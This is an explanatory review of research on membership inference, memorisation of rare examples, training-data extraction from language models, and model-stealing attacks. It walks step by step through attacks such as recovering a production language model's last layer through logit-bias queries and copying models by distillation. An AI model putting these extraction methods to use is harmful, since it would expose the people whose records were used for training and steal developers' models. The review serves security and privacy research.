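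A gap of 8 or 10 points is still fairly big, so these results don't show what happens when there is almost no gap. *Understanding Membership Inferences on Well-Generalized Learning Models* (Long, Bindschaedler and colleagues, 2018) had already tested models whose training and test accuracy differed by about one percentage point or less. Its method first selects only records with few close neighbours, where two records count as close if a set of reference models gives similar outputs for both. It then tests each selected record in much the same way as the version of LiRA that needs less compute.

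The experiments used 100 target models for each dataset, with each record in the training sets of half of them. On MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, the method selected 16 images out of 20,000. When it identified one of these as part of a model's training set, it was right 93% of the time, and it found 74% of the cases in which one of them had been used for training. With a stricter cut-off, it found 24% of the cases, and all 195 of its identifications were correct.

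The attack did much worse on records about people. On census data, it selected 13 people out of 20,000, was right in 74% of its claims and caught about 5% of the cases. On breast-cancer data, it selected 5 patients out of 200 and missed 97% of the cases. Eight of its nine claims were correct, but nine claims are too few to show much about how reliable the attack is. So the MNIST result shows what an attack can achieve without a noticeable generalisation gap, but it isn't typical.

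The 16 MNIST images were too few to affect the gap much. Each model trained on 10,000 images, so even if it trained on all 16 and got them right only for that reason, they would add just 0.16 percentage points. They may add nothing, because training on an image can raise the model's confidence in a label it would have got right anyway. The attack can detect that rise in confidence even though the accuracy gap stays the same.

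Long and colleagues also varied how long they trained the MNIST models. Training accuracy was 97% and test accuracy 96% after a short run, compared with 99% and 98% after a run ten times as long. The gap between training and test accuracy was the same, but the share of cases caught rose from 6% to 74%. The comparison isn't exact, because the method selected different images in the two tests, 28 in the first and 16 in the second. Stopping training early, a standard way to prevent overfitting, would not have helped here, because test accuracy was still rising.

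Penalising large parameters helped more, reducing the number of vulnerable images from 52 to 1 under looser selection settings. It is unclear how exposed the last image remained under the stronger of two penalties, because the attack identified it in 34% of the models according to the paper's introduction, but in 4% according to its results section.

An attacker may not have to query a record to tell whether it was in the training data. For one person in the census data, a strict test on the record itself never detected membership. When Long and colleagues instead queried 15 artificial records whose predictions shifted when that person was in the training set, they detected membership in 14% of the models with no false positives. In their view, a record is at risk when it has a unique influence on the model's answers, and overfitting is only one cause of that influence.

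### Why accurate models memorise rare examples

Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, argues that for many kinds of data a model can't reach the best possible test accuracy without this kind of memorisation, so better training may not remove it.

His argument starts from the idea that a category like "bird" is a mixture of many subpopulations, such as different species, birds seen from different angles, and birds in flight or half hidden by leaves. A few of these are common and many are rare, which statisticians call a long tail. In a training set of n examples, many subpopulations will appear exactly once. If the label of that one example is hard to guess from the rest of the data, the model can only label it correctly by memorising it.

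Whether that is worthwhile depends on how rare the subpopulation is. If it makes up about 1/n of all the data, more cases like it will probably turn up after training, and memorising the example reduces the test error by roughly 1/n. If it is far rarer, the memorised label will almost never be useful again. The learner can't tell the two apart from a single example, so it has to memorise both kinds to get the benefit of the first. Feldman makes the cost of not doing so precise:

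expected error ≥ lowest achievable error + τ × (expected number of one-off examples the model gets wrong)

Here τ is the average frequency of a subpopulation, given that it appeared exactly once in the training set.

Feldman considers 50,000 training examples and 50,000 subpopulations whose frequencies follow Zipf's law, so the second most common is half as frequent as the first, the third is a third as frequent, and so on. About 17% of the training examples are then one-offs, and τ is about 0.47/n. With ten equally common categories, a learner that guessed the labels of the one-offs would be wrong nine times in ten. Guessing adds about 0.47 × 0.17 × 0.9, or 7 percentage points, to an error that is already about 15% for the best possible learner.

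The conclusion depends on several assumptions:

- The learner doesn't know in advance which subpopulations are common.
- Everything in a subpopulation has the same label, and what a model learns from one member carries over to the others.
- The labels of the one-offs are hard to predict from the other data, and most of the recorded labels are correct.
- Subpopulations with a frequency of around 1/n make up a substantial part of the data. Feldman proves that if there are none, ignoring the one-offs costs almost nothing.

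"Generalising well" here means having a low test error, which doesn't imply a small gap between training and test error. The best learner in the numerical example gets every training example right and 15% of new ones wrong, so its gap is 15 points. Average memorisation and the average gap are equivalent, so his theory gives no reason to expect heavy memorisation in a model with almost no gap. It does explain why a developer who aims for the highest test accuracy may end up with a model that has memorised many individual records.

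Some experiments support this. Feldman reports that he and Chiyuan Zhang later found memorised examples in standard image collections, and that removing them from the training data made the models significantly less accurate. Some of these examples were outliers or had the wrong label. Others were correct but unusual, and some of those had a visually similar image in the test set that the model got right only if it had trained on the memorised one. *SoK* (2023), a review of research on memorisation, agrees that mislabelled examples and useful examples of rare groups are statistically indistinguishable during training. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) suggests that memorising rare examples also helps models handle new combinations of rare features. But *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025), a survey,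 says it is unclear how far the theoretical results apply to more typical datasets.

If Feldman is right, limiting memorisation will raise the error more for some groups than for others. In another of his examples, halving how much the model can memorise raises the error by about 1.5 percentage points for a group with 50,000 training examples, and by about 3.5 points for an otherwise identical group with 10,000. People in small groups then get worse predictions unless the model memorises their records, which leaves them more exposed.

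### Recovering text from language models

A language model is trained to predict the next piece of a text, so it can leak its training data by writing it out. In 2019, Nicholas Carlini and others recovered secrets that they had planted in a language model's training data, and in 2021 another group led by Carlini extended extraction to large language models. These attacks build on membership inference, because the attacker needs to know which parts of the generated text are real training data. False positives make this sorting unreliable, which is one reason Carlini and colleagues give for measuring membership inference attacks at low false positive rates.

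The generalisation gap is a poor guide to this kind of leak too. One book is such a small part of a large model's training text that the model could memorise it completely with hardly any effect on its average loss.

Some models have memorised whole books. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues ran more than 3,000 experiments on 200 books and 14 models with public parameters (*Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, 2025). Most of the models had not memorised most of the books, even in part. But Meta's Llama 3.1 70B had memorised a few completely, including *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*. Given only the book's first few words, it would produce nearly all of the book almost word for word.

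*Extracting books from production language models* describes similar tests on commercial models, which users can only query.

In this 2026 paper, attempts to recover books from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3 did not always succeed.

A model can memorise only a limited amount. In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) separate what a model stores about its particular training set from what it learns about language in general. They trained hundreds of models with 500,000 to 1.5 billion parameters, and estimate that GPT-type models can store about 3.6 bits per parameter. As the training set grows, a model memorises more until it reaches this capacity, then memorises less about the particular dataset as it begins to generalise.

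By that estimate, a model with a billion parameters can hold about 450 megabytes. A common rule of thumb is to train on 20 tokens (words or parts of words) per parameter, which leaves at most 0.18 bits of memory per token. On average, such a model can retain very little about any one passage. But a few passages can take up far more memory than average, as the Harry Potter result suggests.

Evidence from membership inference against language models is consistent with this. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) trained more than 4,000 models with 10 million to 1 billion parameters on web text so that they could run LiRA properly in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*. They measured success mainly by AUC, the probability that a random member gets a higher score than a random non-member, where guessing gives 0.5. When the models saw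 each text once and trained on 20 tokens per parameter, AUC ranged from 0.547 to 0.699.

Some earlier papers reported an AUC of around 0.8 with much simpler attacks. Hayes and colleagues explain that those tests took non-members from text written after the model's training data, so an attack could score well by detecting how recent a text was. The figures from Hayes and colleagues are more trustworthy. But AUC is the kind of average that Carlini and colleagues warn against, and a modest AUC doesn't rule out a few badly exposed texts.

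Hayes and colleagues then checked whether the texts most exposed to membership inference were also easy to extract. They took the 1,000 texts that LiRA scored highest against a model with 140 million parameters. Of these, 713 were in the training set, but none was practical to extract. Even for the easiest, an attacker would need about 230,000 attempts for a 90% chance of success. Membership inference relies on a text being more probable than it would have been without training on it, while extraction requires the text to be probable enough for the model to generate it. A rare sentence may become a thousand times more probable after training and still be very unlikely to appear in the model's output. The test used a small model that saw each text once, so it is weak evidence of how the two risks relate in a model like Llama 3.1 70B.

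### Better predictors than the gap

Repetition in the training data is one of the clearest warning signs for extraction. Carlini, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models*, found that the amount of training text a model reproduces grows with the logarithm of the number of copies in the training data, so each tenfold increase in copies adds about the same amount. It also grows with the logarithm of the prompt's length, which the attacker chooses.

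Repeating training data generally makes membership inference easier as well. Hayes and colleagues trained a 44-million-parameter model once on a full dataset and another of the same design twice on half of it, so that both processed the same amount of text. The attack's AUC was 0.620 for the first and 0.744 for the second. For a larger model, AUC rose from 0.573 after one pass through the data to 0.797 after ten. But at very low false positive rates, the attack sometimes found fewer members after the extra passes, and Hayes and colleagues don't explain why.

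Model size matters too, but its effect depends on the amount of data. The 2022 paper found that larger language models reproduce more of their training text, though the pattern was less simple across model families. For image classifiers, the 2021 paper on LiRA found that larger models of the same type leaked more about membership. Hayes and colleagues saw the same when they trained language models of different sizes on a fixed set of 8.3 million texts. The pattern disappeared when they increased the data in step with model size, with an AUC of 0.699 at 85 million parameters and 0.553 at about a billion.

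The third predictor is how unusual an example is. Carlini and colleagues added 1,000 images at a time to the 50,000 in CIFAR-10 and measured how far apart LiRA's two distributions were for each image. The distributions almost coincided for ordinary CIFAR-10 images. They were further apart for images of the same kinds of object from another collection, further still for randomly labelled images from CIFAR-100, and furthest apart for CIFAR-10 images with random labels. In language models, Hayes and colleagues found that the most vulnerable texts tended to be longer and to contain more distinctive words. Texts used late in training were also more vulnerable than those used early.

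If a training set contains many near-copies of a record, an attacker will find it hard to tell whether that particular record was included, which is why Long and colleagues looked for records with few neighbours. But the same copies make a language model more likely to reproduce the text. Removing duplicates therefore reduces the risk of extraction, but it may leave a patient with a unique record just as easy to identify.

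## How is a model copied through its outputs, and where could generalisation matter?

An attacker can copy a model by treating its answers as equations and solving them for the parameters, or by treating the answers as labels and training a new model on them. How well the target generalises hardly affects the first method when the number of parameters is fixed in advance. It could affect the second method, because an overfitted model may have a more complicated decision boundary to reproduce.

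### Solving for the parameters

Logistic regression is a simple classifier that multiplies each input by a weight, adds a constant called the bias, and converts the total into a probability p. The total equals the log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), so anyone who sees the probability can undo the conversion. Take an invented model with two inputs:

| Query | Probability returned | Log-odds | Equation |
|---|---|---|---|
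| (0, 0) | 0.5 | 0 | bias = 0 |
| (1, 0) | 0.731 | 1 | bias + first weight = 1 |
| (0, 1) | 0.269 | −1 | bias + second weight = −1 |

The attacker learns from three queries that the bias is 0 and the weights are 1 and −1, which is the whole model. A model of this kind with d inputs has d + 1 unknowns, so copying it takes d + 1 queries.

This calculation doesn't use the training data. If the developer had trained on 20 noisy records and got badly overfitted weights of 3 and −2, three queries would still be enough. Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*, stress that the number of queries needed doesn't depend on the size of the training set.

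Rounding can complicate this slightly. An overfitted logistic regression sometimes has very large weights. With a weight of 40, the query (1, 0) returns a probability so close to 1 that ordinary computer arithmetic rounds it to exactly 1, which leaves the log-odds undefined. The attacker then has to try a smaller input, such as (0.1, 0), which returns 0.982.

Tramèr and colleagues tested the method on models they had trained. Copying a logistic regression with two categories took 41 queries on average and 113 at most, and the copies gave the same label as the target on every input tested. They also copied a digit classifier hosted by Amazon. The classifier had ten categories with 65 parameters each, and copying it took 650 queries, 70 seconds and about 7 cents. According to the survey *I Know What You Trained Last Summer* (2022), equation-solving attacks need one to four queries per parameter.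 The attacker must know the model's architecture, but the queries can be meaningless inputs.

Decision trees are a partial exception, because their size isn't fixed before training. A tree puts an input through a series of tests until it reaches a "leaf", which holds the answer. Tramèr and colleagues used the returned label and confidence score as a fingerprint for each leaf, then varied one feature at a time to find where the fingerprint changed. With their more efficient version, a tree with 26 leaves took 1,150 queries and one with 318 leaves took 29,609. (The relationship is loose, since a tree with 159 leaves took only 2,752.)

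A tree that grows until it fits every training record will have extra leaves for the mislabelled ones, so overfitting could plausibly mean it takes more queries to copy. But a tree can also have many leaves because its task is complicated. The trees in these tests did different tasks, so the results can't separate the two causes.

### Recovering a neural network

A neural network's equations are harder to solve because the parameters interact. Tramèr and colleagues solved them approximately by adjusting a copy until its probabilities matched the target's. For a small network with 2,225 parameters, 1,112 queries gave 98.2% agreement on test data and 11,125 queries gave 99.96%.

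Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues (2019), in *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks*, went further and calculated the weights directly. Their attack works on networks with one hidden layer of ReLU units, which pass on positive values unchanged and turn negative ones into 0. The output of such a network consists of flat pieces that meet at kinks, and each kink is a place where one unit switches on or off. The attack goes like this:

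1. Move along a straight line through the space of inputs and look for kinks. The slopes at the two ends of a segment show where a single kink would have to be, and one more query checks that it is there.
2. At each kink, measure how the slope changes in every input direction. Only one unit has switched, so the changes give the ratios between that unit's weights, apart from their signs.
3. Use further queries to work out the signs.
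4. Solve for the second layer, which is now an ordinary set of linear equations.

An attacker could recover only the ratios between weights from the outputs, because doubling every weight into a unit and halving every weight out of it leaves the network's behaviour unchanged.

On MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, copies of networks with up to 50,000 parameters agreed with the target on all 10,000 test images. With 100,000 parameters, the copy and target disagreed on about two images. The attacks used between about 150,000 and 1.2 million queries.

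The same attack on CIFAR-10 comes close to a test of poor generalisation. These simple networks classified only 29% to 46% of the photographs correctly, compared with 94% to 98% for the MNIST networks. Yet Jagielski and colleagues found that the attack worked equally well on MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks of the same size, and concluded that only the number of parameters matters. Low accuracy therefore made the models neither easier nor harder to copy. However, they give only one accuracy figure for each network, so the comparison doesn't show how a large gap between training and test accuracy would affect the attack.

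No method can recover every network efficiently. Jagielski and colleagues prove this with networks that output zero everywhere except inside a tiny box. Queries outside the box all return zero, so finding it can take nearly 17 million queries if it restricts three pixels with 256 possible values each. The secret inputs in Yeom and colleagues' subverted models are hidden in a similar way. An attacker who only wanted a copy that behaves normally on ordinary inputs wouldn't need to find them.

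Later attacks extracted deeper ReLU networks. *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (2020) reports copies whose outputs differ from the target's by at most 2^(−45), or about 3 × 10^(−14), on all but one in a billion inputs.

### One layer of a production language model

*Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini, Paleka and colleagues, 2024) explains why these methods don't scale to large language models. The models take words or parts of words as input, so an attacker can't make the tiny input changes needed to measure a slope. They also contain components that the attacks can't handle, have far more parameters, and return answers with limited precision.

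Their own attack starts at the other end of the model and recovers only the last layer. A language model summarises the text so far as a list of h internal numbers, where h is the hidden dimension. The last layer then multiplies this list by a matrix to give every token in the vocabulary a score. Because h is much smaller than the vocabulary, the scores can't vary freely. If h were 2, for example, every list of scores would be a combination of the same two lists. The attacker collects lists of scores until new ones are combinations of earlier ones. The number of independent lists is h, and together they determine the last layer, up to an unknown h × h matrix.

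Commercial services didn't return all the scores, but some returned the log-probabilities of the five likeliest tokens and let users add a bonus to the scores of chosen tokens. An attacker could add a large bonus B to four tokens, which pushed them into the top five alongside the token that was already the likeliest. If y is a returned log-probability and z an original score, then for each of the four

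z(token) − z(likeliest) = y(token) − y(likeliest) − B

Repeating this across the vocabulary gives the full list of scores for one prompt, relative to the likeliest token.

With OpenAI's permission, Carlini and colleagues recovered the last layer of its ada model for about $4 and of babbage for about $12. They found hidden dimensions of 1,024 and 2,048, which OpenAI confirmed. For two versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo, they recovered only the hidden dimension, for $200 and $800, and agreed not to publish it. They estimated that recovering the full layer would cost $2,000 and $8,000 respectively. OpenAI and Google then changed their services to block the attack or make it more expensive.

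Developers choose the hidden dimension before training, so there is no obvious way for overfitting to change the number of independent answers the attacker needs. Training can still change that number slightly. The attack returned 757 for GPT-2 Small, an older open model with a hidden dimension of 768, because the trained model effectively uses only 757 dimensions. Carlini and colleagues saw no obvious way to extend the attack beyond one layer.

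### Training a copy on the target's answers

The second family of attacks doesn't need the target's architecture or precise scores. Oliynyk, Mayer and Rauber (2025), in *Attackers Can Do Better*, call it substitute training. It has three basic steps:

1. Choose inputs. These may be the target's own training inputs, similar data, unrelated data or artificial data.
2. Send them to the target and record the labels or probabilities. Every earlier paper in their review that compared the two got better copies from probabilities.
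3. Train a new model to give the same answers. Some attackers then use this copy to choose more queries and repeat the process.

The attacker's task is easier than the developer's in one way. The developer may have trained on data with wrong labels, but a classifier normally gives the same answer to the same input. The attacker therefore learns a fixed rule from noise-free examples, even if that rule fits noise in the developer's training data.

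The number of examples the attacker needs depends on how complicated the rule is and how well the attacker chooses them. *Exploring Connections Between Active Learning and Model Extraction* (Chandrasekaran, Chaudhuri and colleagues, 2018) points out that active learning, where a learner chooses which examples to have labelled, studies this same problem. The paper shows that any active-learning method that can make up its own inputs also works as an extraction attack. Its simplest case is a single threshold on a line. Finding the threshold to within error ε takes on the order of 1/ε random examples, but only about log(1/ε) queries with a binary search, which halves the remaining interval each time.

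Model B from the first section is an example of this case, with its single threshold at 0.5. Six queries are enough to build a copy that disagrees with it on less than 1% of inputs. Model A, the nearest-neighbour classifier, is much harder to copy. Two neighbouring training points have different labels 18% of the time, so A's answer switches about 180 times as the input goes from 0 to 1, and a binary search finds only one of those switches.

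Suppose instead that the attacker sends evenly spaced queries and gives every other input the answer to the nearest query. Each switch then adds an error of about a quarter of the spacing. For 99% agreement, B takes about 25 queries and A takes about 4,500, so overfitting here multiplies the number of queries needed by 180.

But the number of queries needed to copy the model depends on how many times its output switches, and overfitting is only one possible cause of those switches. If the true rule itself switched 180 times and the developer had enough clean data to learn it, the model would have almost no generalisation gap and would take just as many queries to copy.

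*Beyond Labeling Oracles* (Shafran, Shumailov and colleagues, 2023) gives another example of how a model can become harder to copy while its generalisation gap stays the same. The example starts with a classifier whose boundary is a straight line through the origin, which an attacker can recover from two data points. The boundary is then bent in regions where no real data occurs. The attacker, who doesn't know which regions matter, now has to estimate five parameters from at least six points, or nine from at least ten after further bends. The model's answers on real data haven't changed, so its training and test accuracy haven't either.

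### Accuracy and agreement

Whether A's 180 switches matter also depends on what the attacker wants. According to Jagielski and colleagues, an attacker who wants to use or sell the copy cares about its accuracy on the task, while one who wants to study the target, perhaps to prepare another attack, cares about the copy's agreement with the target.

An attacker who assumed that A had a single threshold, and fitted one to a few hundred of its answers, would end up with something close to Model B. This copy would be about 90% accurate, compared with 82% for A, but it would agree with A on only about 90% of inputs. Someone who needs to know where A goes wrong would need the overfitted details that the copy misses, but an attacker who only wants an accurate model would not.

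Most research measures how accurate the copy is but not how often it agrees with the target. This is the case for 26 of the 44 earlier attacks on image classifiers listed by Oliynyk and colleagues. Accuracy alone can't show whether a copy reproduced the quirks of an overfitted target or smoothed them away.

An attacker with the right data can copy a model accurately using few queries. Jagielski and colleagues attacked a CIFAR-10 classifier that was 95.75% accurate, giving the attacker the target's training images without their labels. Using a method that also learns from unlabelled images, they made a copy with 88.0% accuracy and 88.8% agreement with the target from 250 queries. With 4,000 queries, accuracy rose to 93.3% and agreement to 94.0%.

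A copy can also be worth having when it is much less accurate than the target. Jagielski and colleagues queried a model that had been trained on a billion Instagram images and was 84.2% accurate on ImageNet. They trained copies on its answers for about 130,000 ImageNet images, and the best copy reached 64.5%. The same method with ImageNet's own labels reached 62.5%, so the target's answers were slightly more useful for training than those labels.

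High agreement is harder to reach by training. In another experiment, on small pictures of clothes, Jagielski and colleagues gave the attacker the target's exact training set and the details of its training, but the copies agreed with the target on only 93.4% of test images. Agreement rose only to 93.7% when they also fixed the random starting parameters and the order of the training data, leaving the graphics processors as the only source of randomness. The target was about 90% accurate, so a copy at this level may fail to reproduce many of the target's mistakes.

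Agreement was much lower on inputs other than ordinary images. Without the fixed randomness, it was 67% on adversarial examples and 60% on random noise. Among ordinary test images, the copies disagreed with the target mostly on unusual ones, while nearly all of 90 copies gave the target's answer on the more typical half. Models also tend to memorise unusual examples, which suggests one way overfitting could lower agreement. If the target's answer to an unusual image depends on chance events in its training, a copy trained separately may answer differently.

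### What the attacker already knows

The attacker's own data can matter more than any property of the target. Shafran and colleagues found that access to data like the target's training data mattered more than the strategy for choosing queries. A randomly generated input is hardly ever realistic, and for their CIFAR-10 models they put the chance at one in ten million.

They also question whether copying is worth the money. Labelling all 60,000 CIFAR-10 images would cost about $2,400, so an attack that uses only artificial inputs and needs 20 million queries is worthwhile only if each query costs less than $0.00012. An attacker who already has 3,000 real images, and needs no others, breaks even at $0.80 per query. But the target is then doing little more than labelling images, which the attacker could have paid someone else to do.

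Less reassuringly, Oliynyk and colleagues report an effective attack that uses no real images and fewer queries than the target had training examples. Its inputs came from an image generator, so the attacker still benefits indirectly from any real images the generator was trained on.

To test whether overfitting affects model extraction, a fair comparison has to give the attacker the same data and the same number of queries against each target. Otherwise, a difference in how realistic the queries are could easily be mistaken for an effect of generalisation.

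### Copying a language model by distillation

Training one model on another's outputs is also an ordinary development technique called distillation. A company may use it to make a smaller version of its own model. It becomes model extraction when someone does it to a rival's model without permission.

To distil a commercial language model, an attacker sends it many prompts, saves the replies and trains another model to produce similar ones. Distillation doesn't require the scores or bonuses that Carlini and colleagues relied on, so removing those features from a service won't prevent it. The attacker gets a model that behaves similarly to the target on the kinds of prompt used, but doesn't get the target's parameters.

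Agreement between a copy and its target is harder to define for a language model than for a classifier. A language model can word the same answer in many ways, and often picks one at random, so two replies from the same model may differ. A score on a set of exam questions is easier to calculate, but it measures accuracy and is weak evidence of whether the copy has picked up the target's peculiarities.

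Memorisation by the target probably matters less for this kind of copying than for training-data extraction. If a model has memorised a novel but the attacker only asks it for help with programming, its replies are unlikely to contain the novel, so the copy is unlikely to learn it from them. This doesn't matter to an attacker who only wants the copy for programming.

Carlini and colleagues left open whether precise attacks like theirs threaten developers more than distillation does. They also didn't compare targets that generalise well with targets that generalise badly. Oliynyk and colleagues reviewed 44 attacks, all on image models, so even a clear effect of overfitting there might not carry over to language models.

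## Are overfitted models easier or harder to copy?

Overfitted models are probably harder to copy, at least when the model is an image classifier and the attacker trains the copy on its outputs, but the evidence is weak. In the main experiment, the more overfitted classifiers were harder to copy, but they were also less accurate and had been trained on more difficult datasets. Later experiments gave conflicting results on whether accuracy itself makes a model easier or harder to copy.

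### What the toy models predict

A binary search locates Model B's single threshold to within about 0.001 in ten queries. Model A, the nearest-neighbour classifier with an 18-point generalisation gap, has about 180 thresholds.

Most of these switches come in pairs, one on each side of a point with a flipped label, and the region of wrong answers between them is only about 0.001 wide. A binary search has to start from two inputs with different answers, so the attacker can't find the edges of a region without first getting a query inside it, and has to do this separately for each region.

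An attacker who misses all the islands and learns only the true rule gets a copy that agrees with A on about 90% of inputs. How much better they can do depends on the inputs they have. Suppose they know that A is a nearest-neighbour model, send it 1,000 fresh random inputs and build a nearest-neighbour copy from the answers. This copy agrees with A on about 93% of inputs. If they send A's own 1,000 training inputs instead, the copy agrees with A on every input, because it stores the same points with the same labels.

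In this example, overfitting makes copying harder mainly for an attacker who doesn't have the training inputs. But neither a generalisation gap nor low accuracy is enough to make a model hard to copy. The overfitted logistic regression in the previous section took three queries to copy. A threshold wrongly placed at 0.6 takes only ten, although it scores 82% on new data, the same as A.

### Twenty image classifiers

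Liu and colleagues trained five types of neural network on each of four image datasets, which gave them 20 target models. The images were clothes (FMNIST), faces sorted by race (UTKFace), celebrity faces sorted by make-up and expression (CelebA), and a mixture of animals and vehicles (STL10). They resized every image to 32 by 32 pixels and split each dataset into four equal parts, two for the target and two for the attacker. They trained each target for 300 epochs, or passes through its training data.

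For membership inference, the attacker trained a single shadow model on their images. For model extraction, they sent the images to the target and trained a network of the same type on the probabilities it returned. Liu and colleagues then measured agreement between the copy and the target on the target's test images.

The success of membership inference and the success of model extraction had a correlation of −0.821, where −1 would be a perfect inverse relationship. Targets with larger gaps were easier to attack with membership inference and harder to copy. Liu and colleagues explain that an overfitted model has memorised much of its training data, which an attacker usually doesn't have, so the copy turns out different. They conclude that reducing overfitting to protect privacy makes a model easier to steal.

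One of their figures may be wrong. Their introduction gives an agreement of 0.927 for a ResNet18 network on FMNIST and 0.524 on STL10, but 0.524 is also that STL10 model's test accuracy. The match could be a coincidence, since 0.524 is within the range of agreements they report on STL10 for two other types of network (0.478 to 0.663). It could also be a mistake, like the one later in the paper where they attribute UTKFace accuracies to STL10.

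### Three explanations for one correlation

All 20 targets scored 100% on their training data, so the gap between their training accuracy and their accuracy on new data equals their error rate on new data. For these targets, saying that overfitted models are harder to copy is therefore the same as saying that inaccurate ones are.

The gap also varies with the dataset. The table shows the range of test accuracy across the five network types. The last two columns give the results for SimpleCNN, the simplest type, against an attacker with fresh images.

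| Data | Test accuracy | Gap (points) | Attacker's images | Membership inference accuracy | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FMNIST | 88–92% | 8–12 | 17,500 | 0.559 | 0.932 |
| UTKFace | 79–85% | 15–21 | about 5,500 | 0.626 | 0.907 |
| CelebA | 68–74% | 26–32 | about 50,600 | 0.645 | 0.803 |
| STL10 | 52–59% | 41–48 | about 3,250 | 0.774 | 0.663 |

The datasets' gap ranges don't overlap, so the correlation effectively compares four datasets, and plotting 20 points makes it look stronger than it is. The datasets also differ in the variety of their images and in how many images the attacker had. The number of images can't explain the whole pattern, because the CelebA attacker had by far the most and came third. But the STL10 attacker had the fewest images as well as the most overfitted targets. Liu and colleagues also suggest that difficult data itself makes copying harder.

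Yang (2022) repeated the experiment in *Holistic Risk Assessment of Inference Attacks in Machine Learning* and found the same negative relationship. The study trained three of the same network types for 100 epochs, but it used the same four datasets, so it can't separate the effect of overfitting from that of the choice of data either.

### Training the same model for longer

A fairer comparison keeps the dataset fixed, as Liu and colleagues did when they varied how long target models trained on UTKFace and CelebA. Between 10 and 100 epochs, membership inference became more accurate and agreement between the copies and their targets fell. Both levelled off after 100 epochs.

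This is better evidence than the correlation. Test accuracy usually rises or holds steady over the first 100 epochs, and if it did here, a loss of accuracy can't explain why the copies got worse. However, Liu and colleagues don't report test accuracy for the shorter runs.

Agreement could also have fallen because longer training usually makes a network more confident, and a confident answer gives the copier less information. "Cat 55%, dog 40%" shows that the picture is ambiguous to the target, while "cat 99.9%" adds little to the label. If this is the cause, the drop should mostly disappear when the service returns only labels.

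### Reducing memorisation on purpose

If memorisation makes a model hard to copy, a defence that prevents memorisation should make copying easier. Liu and colleagues trained SimpleCNN at two privacy settings per dataset using DP-SGD, which limits the influence of each training example. The table compares the undefended model with the one trained at the stronger setting (smaller ε), again for an attacker with fresh images.

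| Data | ε | Target's test accuracy | Membership inference accuracy | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | 5.1 | 0.706 → 0.654 | 0.645 → 0.500 | 0.803 → 0.903 |
| FMNIST | 8.4 | 0.903 → 0.830 | 0.559 → 0.500 | 0.932 → 0.928 |
| UTKFace | 7.8 | 0.818 → 0.680 | 0.626 → 0.499 | 0.907 → 0.795 |
| STL10 | 8.8 | 0.516 → 0.347 | 0.774 → 0.501 | 0.663 → 0.501 |

Membership inference fell to the level of guessing on all four datasets, but agreement rose clearly only on CelebA. Agreement hardly changed on FMNIST, and fell by 11 points on UTKFace and 16 on STL10. So a model can leak much less about its training data without becoming easier to copy.

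DP-SGD also made the targets less accurate, so the results don't rule out an effect of memorisation. The rows run from the smallest loss of accuracy to the largest, and the change in agreement follows the same order. Perhaps less memorisation makes a target easier to copy, while more mistakes make it harder. Four rows are too few to establish this, and DP-SGD may affect copying in other ways. For example, the noise it adds during training could leave random quirks in the target that the copy has to reproduce.

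Liu and colleagues also tested distillation as a defence. They replaced the 19-layer network VGG19 with an 11-layer version trained partly on the original labels and partly on the larger network's probabilities.

The STL10 result comes closest in their paper to testing memorisation at constant accuracy. Test accuracy was 58.7% before distillation and 58.8% after. The accuracy of a membership attacker who held part of the training data fell from 0.786 to 0.703, while agreement between the target and a copy made with fresh images rose from 0.589 to 0.618. Their explanation predicts this, but the effect is small. The distilled target also had fewer layers, and it had learned from softened probabilities, which may have made its answers more informative. On UTKFace, agreement changed by about one point, which is no more than the variation between runs.

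### Do the training images help the copier?

According to Liu and colleagues, the copier's problem is that they don't have the memorised data. An attacker who does have it should then make a better copy, as happens with Model A. They tested an attacker who held 70% of the target's training images, and against the undefended SimpleCNN this attacker did worse on every dataset:

| Data | Agreement with fresh images | Agreement with training images |
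|---|---|---|
| FMNIST | 0.932 | 0.906 |
| UTKFace | 0.907 | 0.851 |
| CelebA | 0.803 | 0.754 |
| STL10 | 0.663 | 0.525 |

The attacker with training images had 30% fewer images than the other attacker, which may explain part of the difference. It is probably not the main reason, because with the stronger DP-SGD setting the two attackers were never more than 2.4 points apart, despite the same shortfall in images.

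Liu and colleagues suggest that the target is more confident about its own training images, so its answers about them contain less information. An attacker learns almost nothing when an image classifier labels a clear training photograph of a horse as a horse. The toy model behaves differently because 10% of its training labels are wrong, so when Model A returns a flipped label, the attacker learns something they couldn't have guessed.

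Overfitting therefore seems to affect copying in these experiments partly by making some queries less useful. That effect would protect a model only from an attacker who relies on its training images. The comparison can't rule out the original explanation for attackers with fresh images, because a model's memorised examples may also influence its answers to similar new images.

### Are accurate models easier to copy?

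In the main experiment the gap equalled the test error, so it matters whether accuracy affects copying by itself. The clearest evidence that it does comes from Oliynyk and colleagues, who attacked three CIFAR-10 classifiers with test accuracies of 91.8%, 93.6% and 97.1%. The attacker saw only labels. The table gives agreement after 45,000 queries, with the same type of copy throughout. CINIC-10 is a harder set of photographs for the same task.

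| Target's test accuracy | CIFAR-10 queries | CINIC-10 queries | Artificial image queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 91.8% | 91.7% | 87.8% | 78.8% |
| 93.6% | 93.4% | 89.6% | 77.3% |
| 97.1% | 95.4% | 91.8% | 74.0% |

With real photographs, the more accurate targets were easier to match. Simple arithmetic shows why this can happen. If a is the target's accuracy, c the share of its correct answers that the copy reproduces, and m the share of its mistakes that the copy reproduces, then

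agreement = a × c + (1 − a) × m

Copies usually reproduce a target's correct answers much better than its mistakes, so a target that makes fewer mistakes has fewer answers that are hard to copy. For the target with 93.6% accuracy, a copy of the same type matched 98.4% of the correct answers but 21.1% of the mistakes. For the other two targets, copies of the same type matched 43.6% and 51.4% of the mistakes.

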